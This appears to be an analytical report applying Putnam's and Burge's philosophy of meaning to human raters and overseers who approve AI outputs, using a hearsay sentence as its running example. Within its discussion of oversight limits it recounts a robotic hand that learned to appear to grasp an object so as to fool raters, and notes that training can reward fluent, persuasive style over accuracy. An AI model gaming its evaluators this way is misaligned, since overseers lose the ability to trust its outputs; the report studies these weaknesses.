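# Division of linguistic labor and what human overseers understand when they approve AI outputs

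## Human approval of AI outputs and the question of understanding

Companies that build AI systems rely on people to tell good outputs from bad ones. Some of these people are paid to compare a model's answers, others grade benchmarks, and an ordinary user does the same kind of work when she approves a command that a software agent is about to run. In this report, an overseer is anyone whose approval or score is meant to serve as a check on an AI output. A rater is an overseer who scores outputs for training or evaluation, usually for pay.

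People use words such as "elm" or "hearsay" correctly without being able to say which trees or statements the words apply to, and rely on others to know. Much of what overseers approve is technical, so an overseer can find a sentence intelligible and approve it without being able to tell whether it is true. The value of her approval then depends partly on how words get their meaning, a topic in philosophy, and partly on how developers collect and use human verdicts.

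### How human judgments enter AI systems

The best-known route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model first learns from a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to follow a passage. At that stage it reproduces the harmful parts of the text as readily as the rest. RLHF then pushes the model toward outputs that people prefer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the simplest version in four steps. First, human annotators rank several outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, where several annotators have ranked the same output, the developers combine the rankings, for instance by majority. Third, they use the combined rankings to build a reward model, a second system that can score any output the language model might produce. Fourth, they adjust the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

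Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) write the same procedure in symbols in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The model produces an example *x*, such as a pair of answers, and a human *H* returns feedback *y* = *f*(*H*, *x*, *ε*), where *ε* is random noise. Developers then fit a reward model *r* by minimizing the sum of the losses ℓ(*r*(*x*), *y*) over all the examples, plus a term that keeps the fit from becoming too extreme. The loss is larger when *r* predicts the feedback less well. Finally, they tune the language model to maximize the expected value of *r*(*x*). These later steps receive only *y* from the rater, not the reasons behind it, which are part of *f*.

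One advantage of the method is that people often find it easier to recognize a good answer than to write one. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes two alternatives, in which either another AI system supplies the preferences or a program checks the answer, as it can in mathematics or code. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) adds a third, in which a model scores each response against a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. These methods don't require a person to rate each answer, but they still depend on human judgment, since someone has to decide what the rubric should reward.

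Developers also use human verdicts to evaluate finished models. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), Yang, Chen and colleagues collected 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise preferences from practicing attorneys on 30 legal tasks, and valued the attorneys' time at about $48,500. At that price, a developer might give legal text to raters who are not lawyers.

Finally, people approve AI outputs when they use the system. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by the AI company Anthropic, explains that its programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for approval before it ran commands or modified files. In August 2026 the company made an automated check the default on several of its plans, so many of these decisions no longer reach a person. Users still answer the remaining requests with a yes or a no.

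### Why oversight became a problem of knowledge

"Scalable oversight" usually refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems that know or can do more than they do. The term originally had a somewhat different meaning, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) traces two definitions. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues were concerned with making effective use of limited human oversight. By 2022, Bowman and colleagues were concerned with systems that might outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. A developer can address a shortage of oversight in the 2016 sense by hiring more raters, but this doesn't help if none of them can judge the output.

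Google DeepMind, which prefers the term "amplified oversight", gives the example of a person trying to judge how good a move by the Go program AlphaGo is. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard that feedback should be as good as a person would give if she understood all of the system's reasons for producing the output and could reflect on the decision without limit. Its main proposal for getting closer to that standard is to have AI systems point out flaws to the human judge. In a hypothetical example, a model drafts contracts of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify one, but if a second model points to a few defective lines, a person can quickly judge whether the defect is real. This is plausible for a lawyer, or for a client who can see that a clause defeats her purpose, but much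 less obvious for a reader who doesn't know what the words in those lines apply to.

The quantity of AI output is a separate difficulty. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an agent may work faster than a person can review, or outside the reviewer's expertise. Bodkin and colleagues think quantity will overwhelm reviewers long before AI output exceeds expert understanding, and they point out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. They also know of no documented case of a leading laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production. For now, then, much of the oversight depends on how well individual overseers understand the text they review.

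### The division of linguistic labor

In *Meaning and Reference*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam (1973) compared a community to a factory in which people have different jobs. Some wear gold wedding rings, some sell them, and some test whether a piece of metal is gold. Everyone to whom gold matters has to acquire the word "gold", but hardly anyone has to learn how to recognize the metal, because a wearer or seller who is in doubt can ask someone who knows how. Putnam called this arrangement the division of linguistic labor. For some words, only some speakers know the criteria for applying them, and the others rely on those speakers. This is not true of "chair", since practically everybody who uses the word can pick out a chair. Putnam also concluded that meanings are not in the head, but that claim needs more argument than the gold example supplies.

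Putnam writes that sellers can do without a test for gold in a society where fake gold is uncommon and an expert is easy to consult. Both conditions matter for oversight because a rating task may meet neither. Nobody would need the rater if wrong answers were too rare to be a concern, and she may have no expert to consult. Worse, when a developer asks her whether a technical sentence is accurate, she is in the position of the person who tests the metal, but she understands the sentence's terms no better than the ring-wearer understands "gold".

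### One sentence and four grounds for approving it

Suppose a rater with no legal training has to mark each sentence of a model's answer to a question about a trial as accurate or inaccurate. One sentence is "The statement is admissible under an exception to the hearsay rule," and she marks it accurate.

To check the sentence, she would need to know a fair amount of law. Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, reproduced in the University of Iowa's *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)*, defines hearsay for United States federal courts as a statement that someone made other than while testifying at the present trial or hearing, and that a party offers to prove what the statement asserts. Rule 802, in Indiana University's copy, excludes hearsay unless a federal statute, another of the rules or a Supreme Court rule allows it. *Rule 803* lists exceptions, each with its own conditions. An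 "excited utterance", for instance, must relate to a startling event, and the speaker must have made it while still under the stress of that event.

The definition is harder to apply than it looks. *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives two examples from LegalBench, a public collection of legal test questions. In the first, a witness's testimony that her friend Susan told her Tom was in town is hearsay, because a party offers it to prove that Tom was in town. In the second, a party tries to prove that Arthur knew English by offering the fact that he told Bill, in English, that he thought Mary had robbed the bank. This isn't hearsay, because the remark is offered to show which language Arthur spoke, not whether Mary robbed the bank. If the model's sentence were about Arthur's remark, it would be false even if the judge admitted the remark, since a statement that isn't hearsay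 needs no exception. Language models do make mistakes about what counts as hearsay. *Trace2Policy* (2026) reports a model that treated statements about the speaker's own state of mind as falling outside the hearsay rule. In law they are hearsay admitted under an exception, which sounds much the same to a lay reader.

The rater may have based her mark on understanding the sentence and checking it. Even without training, she could have read the rules, worked out what the statement was supposed to prove, and gone through the conditions of the exception one at a time.

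She may instead have matched the sentence to a source, such as a lawyer's reference answer supplied with the task or a web page that lists excited utterances among the exceptions. Her mark is then as reliable as the source and the match. If the speaker had calmed down two days before making the statement, the model's sentence would still match the web page, and she would have no reason to look further.

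She may simply have trusted the model because its earlier answers had seemed reliable or because she thought it had more legal knowledge than she does. In that case, her mark repeats the model's judgment.

Finally, she may have judged only the style. The sentence is grammatical and confident, and it sounds like something a lawyer would write. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models sat the qualifying examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, and the committee that marked their answers feared that "deceptive fluency" would lead inexperienced practitioners to accept flawed arguments. Today's models are much stronger than those of 2025, but the pattern persists. *LegalScope* (November 2026) found that faulty answers to real cases still cited plausible rules in fluent prose, while their conclusions relied on an over-broad rule, left out a condition or depended on facts that the model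 had added.

The record contains the same entry, "accurate", in all four cases. In the notation of Casper and colleagues, *y* is identical and only *f* differs. The difference would show if the sentence were false. Suppose, for example, that it made a false claim about Arthur's remark. The rater who checked would mark it inaccurate, and the rater with a source might too, if the source covered such cases. The raters in the other two cases would still mark it accurate.

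It is hard to tell from a rater's approvals whether she checked the outputs or simply trusted the model. Suppose a model writes 100 sentences about hearsay, of which 90 are true. A rater who trusts the model marks all 100 accurate, while one who checks everything correctly marks only the 90 true sentences accurate. Their ratings differ only on the ten false sentences, so an auditor must already know which sentences are false to tell the raters apart. Using several raters doesn't solve the problem, because, as Yang and colleagues note, high agreement may mean only that they all responded to the same surface cues.

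Lumbroso (2026) observes in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that a person who understands nothing can satisfy a system that only ever asks people to approve or reject. Lumbroso adds that a one-word approval can follow real deliberation, provided the reasons are on record and the approver has read them. Bodkin and colleagues go further and call approval of AI-written output without comprehension "meaningless". That seems too strong as a general claim, because a rater who matches sentences to a sound reference answer will catch some errors without understanding the law, so her marks carry information. The claim does fit the rater who goes by style. It also fits the rater who trusts the model, at least if her mark is supposed to be a check on that model.

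Mistaken approvals matter more in training, because the reward model learns what raters approve, which may not be what is good. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people gave feedback on a simulated robotic hand meant to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it, and the raters couldn't tell the difference because they saw only flat images of a three-dimensional scene. Similarly, if raters judge legal text by its style, training pushes the model to produce legal style.

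### Ignorance, inattention and unclear instructions

A rater may wrongly approve an output because she lacks the knowledge to catch the error, because she has the knowledge but doesn't check, or because she answers a different question from the one the developer had in mind. These approvals look the same in the data, and people who discuss "rater error" often don't distinguish them.

Casper and colleagues separate ignorance from inattention. They class mistakes from limited time, attention or care as tractable, meaning better practice within RLHF can reduce them. They class the inability to evaluate difficult tasks as fundamental, because it persists even when people have perfect information and extended time. Extra time is therefore a rough test of which problem an overseer has. A tired lawyer given another hour will probably find a missing condition, whereas an untrained rater may still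 not notice it.

In an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each saw one permission prompt whose text the experimenters had replaced with a plainly dangerous command. Testers blocked it about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts. The decline is most likely due to inattention, since people don't forget what a dangerous command is within one session. The low starting rate is harder to interpret, because some testers may never have known what the command would do. Anthropic published these results in support of its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Reviewers in institutions can become inattentive too. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes overloaded reviewers who keep approving at the usual rate but pass some items in batches and judge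 others by the submitter's reputation.

Lack of agreement about the task is the least noticed failure. Coyne argues that developers rarely make explicit what annotators are supposed to do, and distinguishes three possibilities. Annotators may be extending the designers' judgment, in which case they should answer as the designers would. They may be supplying evidence about some fact, which for most factual matters requires credentials of some kind. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how a system should behave. A question about the hearsay rule looks like a request for evidence about a legal fact, but a rater who reads "Is this sentence accurate?" could reasonably take it to ask whether the sentence agrees with the reference answer, or whether it would pass under the company's guidelines. On either reading, she may correctly answer the question as she understood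 it and still give the wrong answer to the question the developer meant.

Expertise alone does not guarantee agreement. In *LegalScope*, two practicing lawyers independently scored the same answers to real cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they reached 0.68 on whether the citations were relevant and 0.56 on whether the argument was valid. Their disagreement could reflect hard cases or different ideas of what a "valid" argument is, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

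## How words can mean more than their users know

The comparison with a factory was not enough to support Putnam's claim that meanings are not in the head. He gave the full argument two years later, in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), where he challenged two assumptions that philosophers had long held together. The first is that knowing what a word means is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state. The second is that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things the word is true of. If both are true, two people whose minds are exactly alike must be talking about the same things whenever they use the same word. Putnam looked for cases in which two such people use the same word with different extensions.

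### Matching minds, different extensions

The best-known case is Twin Earth, an imaginary planet almost exactly like ours. The liquid in its rivers and lakes isn't H2O but another compound, whose long formula Putnam shortens to XYZ. Nobody can tell the two liquids apart at normal temperatures, and the inhabitants, who speak English, call theirs "water". Putnam imagines a man called Oscar on Earth in 1750, when no chemist on either planet knew what the local liquid was made of. Oscar has an exact duplicate on Twin Earth, with the same thoughts and feelings. In Putnam's view, Oscar's word "water" already applied to H2O, and his duplicate's applied to XYZ. Each man used the word for whatever was the same liquid as the stuff around him, although chemists would not discover its composition for about another fifty years.

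Nobody in that story is an expert on water, but experts matter in Putnam's next example. Only a metallurgist can tell aluminum pans from molybdenum ones, and on Twin Earth the names of the two metals are swapped. Ordinary speakers on the two planets may have exactly the same ideas about "aluminum" while talking about different metals. Putnam then turns to a real example, his own inability to tell an elm from a beech. His concepts of the two trees are the same, yet each word still refers to the right kind of tree when he uses it. Since nothing in his own mind accounts for the difference, he concludes that the linguistic community as a whole must determine what such words refer to.

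In Putnam's examples, a word's meaning depends on two things outside the speaker's head, the nature of the stuff she talks about and the community she belongs to. The meaning of a legal word depends almost entirely on the community. A statement counts as hearsay because of how rule-makers and courts have defined the term, since hearsay has no hidden chemical structure that could settle the question.

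Putnam conjectured that every linguistic community divides its linguistic labor for at least some words, through a "structured cooperation" between lay speakers and experts. He expected the number of such words to grow with science and with the division of labor in general. "Water" wasn't one of them before chemistry, but today few adults could distinguish water from a liquid that superficially resembles it. He compared many words to a steamship, which needs a crew, and complained that philosophers had thought of words as tools like a hammer, which one person can use. He offered his conjecture as a hypothesis for sociolinguists to investigate, and researchers have since tested parts of his theory on ordinary speakers.

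### What a competent speaker has to know

According to Putnam, a speaker has acquired a word if other speakers accept her use of it, and if her place in the world and the community gives the word its standard extension. For others to accept her use, she has to know the word's stereotype, a conventional idea of what a typical example is like. There isn't much point in discussing tigers with someone who points to a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger.

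Stereotypes differ greatly in how much they contain. To count as knowing the word "tiger", an English speaker must know that tigers are striped and be able to tell them from leopards. For "elm", it is enough to know that elms are common deciduous trees, and for "molybdenum", it may be enough to know that it is a metal. These requirements are a matter of local custom. Putnam imagines a tribe in which a person who couldn't recognize an elm would count as not knowing the word for it. A stereotype can also be false, as when people in New England three hundred years ago associated "witch" with pacts with Satan. Putnam thinks most stereotypes are fairly accurate as far as they go, because otherwise people could hardly communicate.

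The stereotype of "hearsay" is probably something like "a secondhand report that courts tend to distrust". It fits both Susan's remark about Tom and Arthur's remark in English about the bank robbery, although only Susan's is hearsay. A rater who relies on the stereotype will sort many cases correctly but get Arthur's wrong. Other speakers will still accept her use of the word, because they set the standard for acceptable use to suit conversation, where someone who needs to know whether a remark is hearsay can usually ask a lawyer.

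### Believing what one half understands

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, extended the point from words to thoughts. His example is a patient who has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it, including that it can stiffen the joints and that there are several kinds. The patient also fears it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

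Burge then imagines a different community, but keeps the patient's body, sensations and history the same up to the moment he speaks to the doctor. Doctors and informed laymen in this community also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in the patient's thigh, and dictionaries record this use. In the last step, Burge argues that the word no longer means arthritis. The patient has no other word that does, so he can't be thinking that he has arthritis in his thigh. He has a different thought, which is true if he has the ailment he fears. The two patients have different beliefs, although their situations differ only in how other people use a word.

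Sawyer (2003) points out in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism* that this isn't a deductive proof. A critic can interpret the altered case differently, but will then have to reinterpret much of what people ordinarily say about each other's beliefs. Greenberg (2007) says in *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought* that Burge's arguments have convinced most philosophers that a person can have thoughts involving a concept she hasn't mastered. Some philosophers disagree, including McKinsey, who thinks in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'* that the argument comes nowhere near showing what people have taken it to show.

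The patient's position is close to the rater's. He has a false belief about arthritis, the disease his doctor treats. If he had been thinking of a private category that included his thigh, the doctor would have had nothing to correct.

Burge later described the opposite kind of person, in a case Sawyer retells. A man can pick out sofas as reliably as anyone and knows the usual truisms about them, but comes to suspect that they are works of art or religious objects rather than furniture for sitting on. He would be an excellent judge of whether a photograph shows a sofa. Sawyer says that the man fully grasps the concept but has a wrong theory of sofas, whereas someone who can sort only some of the cases typically has a partial grasp. The rater who marks sentences about hearsay has roughly the reverse problem, since she may be able to repeat the usual truisms without being able to sort the cases.

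### Connecting words and applying them

Marconi (1995), in *On the Structure of Lexical Competence*, supplies terms for this difference. Inferential competence is knowing how a word connects with other words, for instance that elms are trees. Referential competence is knowing how a word connects with the world, for instance being able to pick out an elm. In his book *Lexical Competence*, Marconi objects that the standard theories explain how a sentence's meaning depends on its words but not what the words themselves mean. He proposes studying people's competence with words instead.

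Some evidence suggests that the two abilities are also separate in the brain. *Inferential and referential lexical semantic competence*, a review of that evidence, reports that data from patients support a "double dissociation", meaning that brain damage can impair either ability while largely sparing the other.

The distinction is less tidy for legal words. Marconi is thinking of perception, but a lawyer doesn't recognize hearsay by looking at it. She works out what a party is trying to prove with the statement and reasons from the definition. The more of that reasoning a lay reader can follow, the closer her inferential competence brings her to applying the word. A patient rater with the text of the rules is therefore better placed to apply "hearsay" than someone who has only read that elms are trees is to apply "elm". But most raters who know the word "hearsay" don't know the rules. They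 know that it is a kind of evidence, that courts often exclude it and that there are exceptions, which is enough to follow the model's sentence and find it plausible.

### From shared meaning to approval without grounds

Speakers who understand a word imperfectly usually still intend to use it in the same sense as everyone else. When they do, it is the community's meaning that enters into what they say, as De Brabanter and Leclercq, in *From Semantic Deference to Semantic Externalism to Metasemantic Disagreement*, explain. This is semantic deference, letting others settle what one's own word means or applies to. Together with the division of linguistic labor, it yields an argument about the rater who marks "The statement is admissible under an exception to the hearsay rule" as accurate:

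1. By deference, her word "hearsay" applies to the same statements as a lawyer's does.
2. When she marks the sentence accurate, she therefore endorses the same claim that a lawyer would take it to make.
3. That claim is true only if the particular statement is hearsay and meets the conditions of an exception.
4. Telling whether "hearsay" applies to a particular statement is the labor that she, like most speakers, leaves to lawyers.
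5. Her approval therefore has a definite content, but sharing the meaning of the words gives her no grounds for it.

In the model's sentence, "admissible" and "rule" point clearly to the legal sense of "hearsay", and a rater who would accept a lawyer's correction is using the word in that sense, however little she knows about it. In everyday talk "hearsay" often just means rumor, and a person who dismisses office gossip as hearsay isn't relying on the rules of evidence. Engelhardt (2019), in *Ideal DoLLs as Ideology* ("DoLL" is short for division of linguistic labor), gives a similar example. English has a botanical word "fruit", for which speakers defer to botanists, and a legal word "fruit", for which they defer to legal authorities. Only a speaker who refuses correction avoids sharing the standard meaning. *Individualism and Interpretation* describes someone who goes on calling stools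 "chairs" after others have pointed out that this isn't standard usage, and who therefore means something different by "chair".

A different worry is that the rater endorses only the words. Someone who marks a Polish sentence as true without knowing any Polish believes, at most, that the sentence is true, whatever it means. Burge's example of the patient suggests that the hearsay rater understands more than this. The rater knows the stereotype and can draw some correct inferences, so it is natural to say she believes the statement is admissible. On a stricter standard for belief, her approval has less content than the argument allows, and her grounds for it are no better.

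The argument applies to only some sentences that contain "hearsay", so a rater may be able to check one line of an answer but not the next. She can check "Courts generally exclude hearsay" with inferential competence alone. She could also reject an answer in which a remark is called "not hearsay" but then admitted under an exception to the hearsay rule, because the two parts don't fit together. But she has no grounds for approving a sentence that classifies a case.

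A person who leaves it to experts to identify gold can still have excellent grounds for calling her ring gold, if a jeweler has tested it and told her the result. Her belief then rests on epistemic deference, which means taking a claim as true because a source says so, without judging the grounds oneself. Cappelen and Deutsch, in *Reference Without Deference*, distinguish semantic deference, in which a speaker wants to refer to whatever the experts refer to, from epistemic deference, in which she gives high credence to what they tell her about the subject.

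Semantic deference doesn't require contact with an expert. The rater's word "hearsay" can mean what lawyers mean by it even if she has never met a lawyer. Epistemic deference requires someone to have formed a view about the particular statement and told her. Unless a lawyer has looked at the sentence, the only source for such a view is the model that wrote it. Perhaps a model can sometimes be the expert, but a rater who repeats its verdict hasn't checked that verdict.

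Burge might object, since he later defended the principle that all testimony counts in favor of what it asserts unless something counts against it, and that a hearer needn't know that her source is reliable. *The Ad Verecundiam Fallacy And Appeals To Expert Testimony* (2006) argues that this principle leaves no adequate way to distinguish legitimate appeals to authority from fallacious ones. Even if Burge is right, and even if a model's output counts as testimony, the principle would entitle the rater only to believe the sentence. A developer asks for her mark to find out whether the sentence deserves belief, and for that purpose her entitlement adds nothing to the model's output.

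A variant of Burge's thought experiment makes the gap easier to see. In this variant, a country's rules count every remark made out of court as hearsay, no matter what a party wants to prove with it, except for remarks that serve only to show which language the speaker knew. If the model's sentence is about Arthur's remark, it is true in that country and false under the United States federal rules. The same rater, with the same schooling and the same casual acquaintance with the word, would mark the sentence accurate in both countries. Her reasons are the same whether the sentence is true or false, so she can't use them to determine which it is. A lawyer's reasons would differ between the two countries, because she would have read different rules. The legal word "fruit" does vary in this way. According to Engelhardt, it excludes tomatoes in the United States and includes carrots in the European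 Union.

The rater can't detect the problem by introspection, because the sentence seems the same to her in both countries. Some philosophers think this counts against Burge's view, because people should be able to know what they are thinking without investigating their surroundings. Jackman replies in *Deference and Self-Knowledge* that theories which tie meaning to the individual have at least as much trouble explaining such knowledge. Whoever is right, a rater's feeling that she knows what she is approving is poor evidence that she can judge it.

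Experts also rely on others for the meanings of some words. *The Semantic deference in trial* observes that physicians, engineers and town planners are often as indispensable as lawyers for applying legal provisions. A lawyer who rates an answer about an injury claim may fully understand "negligence" but depend on a physician for the meaning of the injury's name. A developer who hires a lawyer therefore gets a competent judge of some words in the answer, but perhaps not all of them.

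### If deference doesn't fix meaning

Individualists hold that what a person means depends only on facts about that person. Some of them say that Burge's patient has his own concept, which covers ailments of both the joints and the thighs, and that what he tells the doctor is true. Åsa Wikforss, whose position Sawyer examines, rejects both this view and Burge's conclusion. She argues that the patient need not have made a conceptual mistake. Doctors could be wrong about the disease and might one day discover that arthritis also afflicts the ligaments. If so, the two communities in Burge's example may share one concept but hold different theories of the disease, and the patient's thoughts may be the same in both.

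Sawyer makes two replies. First, Burge stipulated that the word correctly applies only to ailments of the joints, so someone assessing the example can't suppose that the patient's doctors are mistaken, even though the doctors themselves couldn't rule that out. Second, the sofa case supports Burge's conclusion without involving any conceptual mistake. Both replies seem sound. Wikforss's doubt is also harder to raise about hearsay, because research could show that doctors misunderstood a disease, but it is hard to see how it could show that the drafters of a rule were wrong in the same way about what they had defined.

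Raters would be no more useful if the individualists were right. Suppose a rater uses "hearsay" to mean any secondhand report, and she marks the model's sentence accurate because it is true in that sense. She has grounds for her verdict, but the verdict isn't about the law. The developer doesn't know what she means by the word, and so will record her verdict as a judgment about the law.

Cappelen and Deutsch accept that people share meanings despite having very different beliefs, but deny that deference has anything to do with it. Someone who thinks religious gurus are the experts on arthritis and defers to them can still mean arthritis by "arthritis", and so can someone who regards experts as part of a repressive social order and refuses to defer to anybody. One of the two was once on a flight with all the world's experts on quotation, and if the plane had crashed, people could still have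 used the word "quotation". It is also hard to say who the relevant experts are. A leading authority on arthritis may speak only Mandarin, or may speak English and misunderstand the English word.

Cappelen and Deutsch's examples make it very doubtful that each speaker needs an attitude of deference. They are less convincing when they claim that Putnam's reliance on experts was only ever epistemic, a matter of finding out whether something is gold. Putnam wrote that lay speakers' use of certain words depends on cooperation with those who know the criteria, and that only the state of the whole community fixes the extension. This is a claim about meaning, though it doesn't require anyone to intend to defer. If Cappelen and Deutsch are right about deference, the argument about raters needs a small change. The rater shares the lawyers' meaning because she belongs to a community in which the word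 has that meaning, whatever she thinks about lawyers. That makes it even easier for her to mean hearsay by "hearsay", so sharing the meaning is even weaker evidence that she can apply the word.

Cohnitz and Haukioja, in *Variation in Natural Kind Concepts*, give the individual speaker a larger role. They agree that a word's extension can depend on hidden facts or on experts, but think it does so only because speakers are disposed to let it. People use language to coordinate by reacting to one another's words and correcting their own usage. If an outside fact fixed a word's extension independently of these reactions, that extension would explain nothing about how people communicate. On this view, whether a rater means what lawyers mean depends on what she would do if a lawyer corrected her. She is using the legal word if she would say "then it isn't hearsay after all", but may not be if she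 would ignore the correction. In that case, her mark would have the same defect as the one based on a private meaning.

### When deference follows power

In Putnam's and Burge's examples, people who know less defer to people who know more. Engelhardt considers this an idealization. The mere existence of botanists doesn't determine what every use of "fruit" applies to, because people also use the word in tax law, where they defer to the courts. What a word applies to must therefore depend on whom speakers systematically defer to, and those people may not be the best informed.

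Engelhardt's main example is *Nix v. Hedden*, an 1893 case in which the United States Supreme Court decided that tomatoes, although botanically fruits, were vegetables for import tax purposes. Officials would still have taxed tomatoes as vegetables even if a few dozen scholars who understood the relevant law far better than any of the justices had publicly argued for the opposite result. They would have done so even if lobbyists had also bribed the justices and everyone had found the Court's published reasons unconvincing. People defer to the Court on this word because of its institutional position.

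This seems right, and it changes what it means to be an expert on hearsay. Rule-makers and judges decide which statements are hearsay, and a practicing lawyer is an expert because she knows what they have decided. A rater could therefore follow the best-reasoned scholarly article on evidence and still be wrong about the law. But the source of the Court's authority doesn't affect whether the rater has grounds, because she still has to find out whether the statement is hearsay.

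Engelhardt also argues that race and sex shape deference in the same way. If a community-wide norm makes it appropriate for members of one group to correct everyone else's use of a word, then semantic deference for that word goes to that group. Engelhardt finds evidence of such norms in "mansplaining" and in the similar behavior of some white people toward others. In one example of mansplaining, a man at a party lectured the writer Rebecca Solnit about an important book without realizing she had written it. Engelhardt concludes that for nearly all English words, deference goes to socially dominant speakers.

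That is much less convincing. Engelhardt's condition concerns corrections that the hearer ought to accept, whereas the examples show only that some people feel free to make them. Engelhardt mentions men correcting female gynecologists about the word "vulva", but there is no sign that they have changed what the word applies to. Engelhardt also allows that a stronger norm can override the usual one, and deference to medical knowledge is an obvious candidate. Power does seem to fix what a word applies to when an institution enforces its own usage, as the tax authorities did with tomatoes, but a widespread habit of talking down to people doesn't have that effect.

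A rating project may resemble the tax office in this respect. Suppose a company writes guidelines about what counts as hearsay, corrects raters who depart from them and stops sending work to those who persist. If the raters accept that the guidelines settle the matter, "hearsay" may come to mean, within the project, whatever the guidelines class as hearsay. The raters will agree with one another, and their marks will be correct by the project's usage even where a court would classify the statements differently. If the raters instead take the guidelines as information about the law, their marks on those same statements will be mistaken. Agreement among the raters will not reveal the problem in either case, and the developer will find it only by having someone who knows the law read the guidelines.

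## When trusting an expert is reasonable, and whether a model can be the expert

A rater who shares the lawyers' meaning of "hearsay" still needs grounds for marking a particular sentence accurate, but she may be able to rely on someone else's. People hold many beliefs this way. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists some that he held without evidence of his own, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of the carburetor.

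### Believing on someone else's evidence

Hardwig argues that it is rational for a patient with no evidence for a doctor's claim to believe it if she has good reasons to think that the doctor, who does have evidence, has good reasons for it. This holds even if she could never carry out the doctor's inquiry, judge its quality or understand its results. Otherwise, the more a society knew, the less rational its members' beliefs would be, since each member could check a smaller share of what was known. Someone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who deferred.

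Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data perhaps another 50. Five groups searched more than two million pictures to isolate 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors wouldn't know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. If that means nobody knows the result, much of modern science isn't knowledge. Hardwig says we can avoid this conclusion by accepting either that a person can know something without having the evidence, and perhaps without fully understanding it, or that the community knows it and no single member does.

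The case for approval without understanding is strongest when a rater marks the hearsay sentence accurate because a competent lawyer has checked it and told her so. It seems unfair to complain that she can't explain the rule. On Hardwig's view, she would be irrational to overrule the lawyer based on her own reading.

However, Hardwig says that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. The physicists met this condition. A few of them drafted the paper, and the team then met to argue about how to analyze the data, so members could challenge the parts they understood. Hardwig adds that a person who defers contributes no evidence of her own, so the case for a claim is no stronger after she learns that an expert has evidence for it. This is a problem only if someone wants to use her agreement as a check.

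### Knowledge without understanding

A common view in epistemology is that testimony can pass on knowledge but not understanding. *On epistemic dependence* (Shevchenko, 2024) lists a possible gap between the two among the undesirable consequences of accepting Hardwig's thesis uncritically. The view fits the definition in *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) of an expert as someone who has a large stock of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply them to new questions. A listener who accepts what the expert tells her can acquire one of those beliefs, but she doesn't acquire the skill.

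A rater can learn from a lawyer that Arthur's remark about the bank robbery isn't hearsay when a party offers it to show that he spoke English. If the party instead offers the remark to prove that Mary robbed the bank, the lawyer will see that the answer changes, but the rater knows only the earlier answer and may repeat it.

The lawyer could explain the rule, and the rater might come to understand it. But she would have to work through the explanation until she could handle the changed case herself, and by then she would no longer be relying on the lawyer's word. Testimony can help someone understand, but accepting it isn't enough.

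Whether a rater's missing understanding matters depends on the task. She needs only a reliable source to record a correct verdict on one sentence, but she needs some of the expert's skill to judge sentences that no expert has seen.

### What a rater can learn about a model

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) distinguishes two ways for a novice to choose between experts who disagree. She can try to settle the question herself, or she can assess the experts. Goldman takes the second approach because his novice has no opinions on the subject that she can safely use. He calls a statement "epistemically esoteric" if a novice understands it but can't judge whether it is true, as with the model's sentence about hearsay.

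Information about a speaker can greatly affect whether it is reasonable to trust them. In one of Goldman's examples, a person with closed eyes hears someone describe the passing cars, then opens her eyes and finds that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Goldman discusses five kinds of evidence a novice might have about experts: their arguments, how many other experts agree with them, what other experts think of their competence, their interests, and their past record. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, argues that choosing between two AI systems is similar enough to a novice's choice between experts for consensus, bias and track record to guide it too. However, a rater usually sees only one model and has less evidence about it than this comparison suggests.

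A novice can sometimes follow an expert's arguments and see that the conclusion is right, but more often the arguments rest on claims that only experts can assess. She may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, which Goldman regards as an inconclusive sign of greater expertise. A rater can ask a model for arguments, but unless the developer has arranged a debate between models, nobody argues the other side, and she can judge only how smoothly the model responds. Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are, and cites Scott Brewer's observation that demeanor is especially untrustworthy where people pay well for it. RLHF can also reward a persuasive manner.

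Agreement can also mislead. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, a thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru alone. Similarly, ten matching answers from one model may provide little more evidence than one answer. The repeated answers add evidence only if the model repeats its true answers more consistently than its false ones. A second model is a better source, but it may have learned the same mistake from the same web pages.

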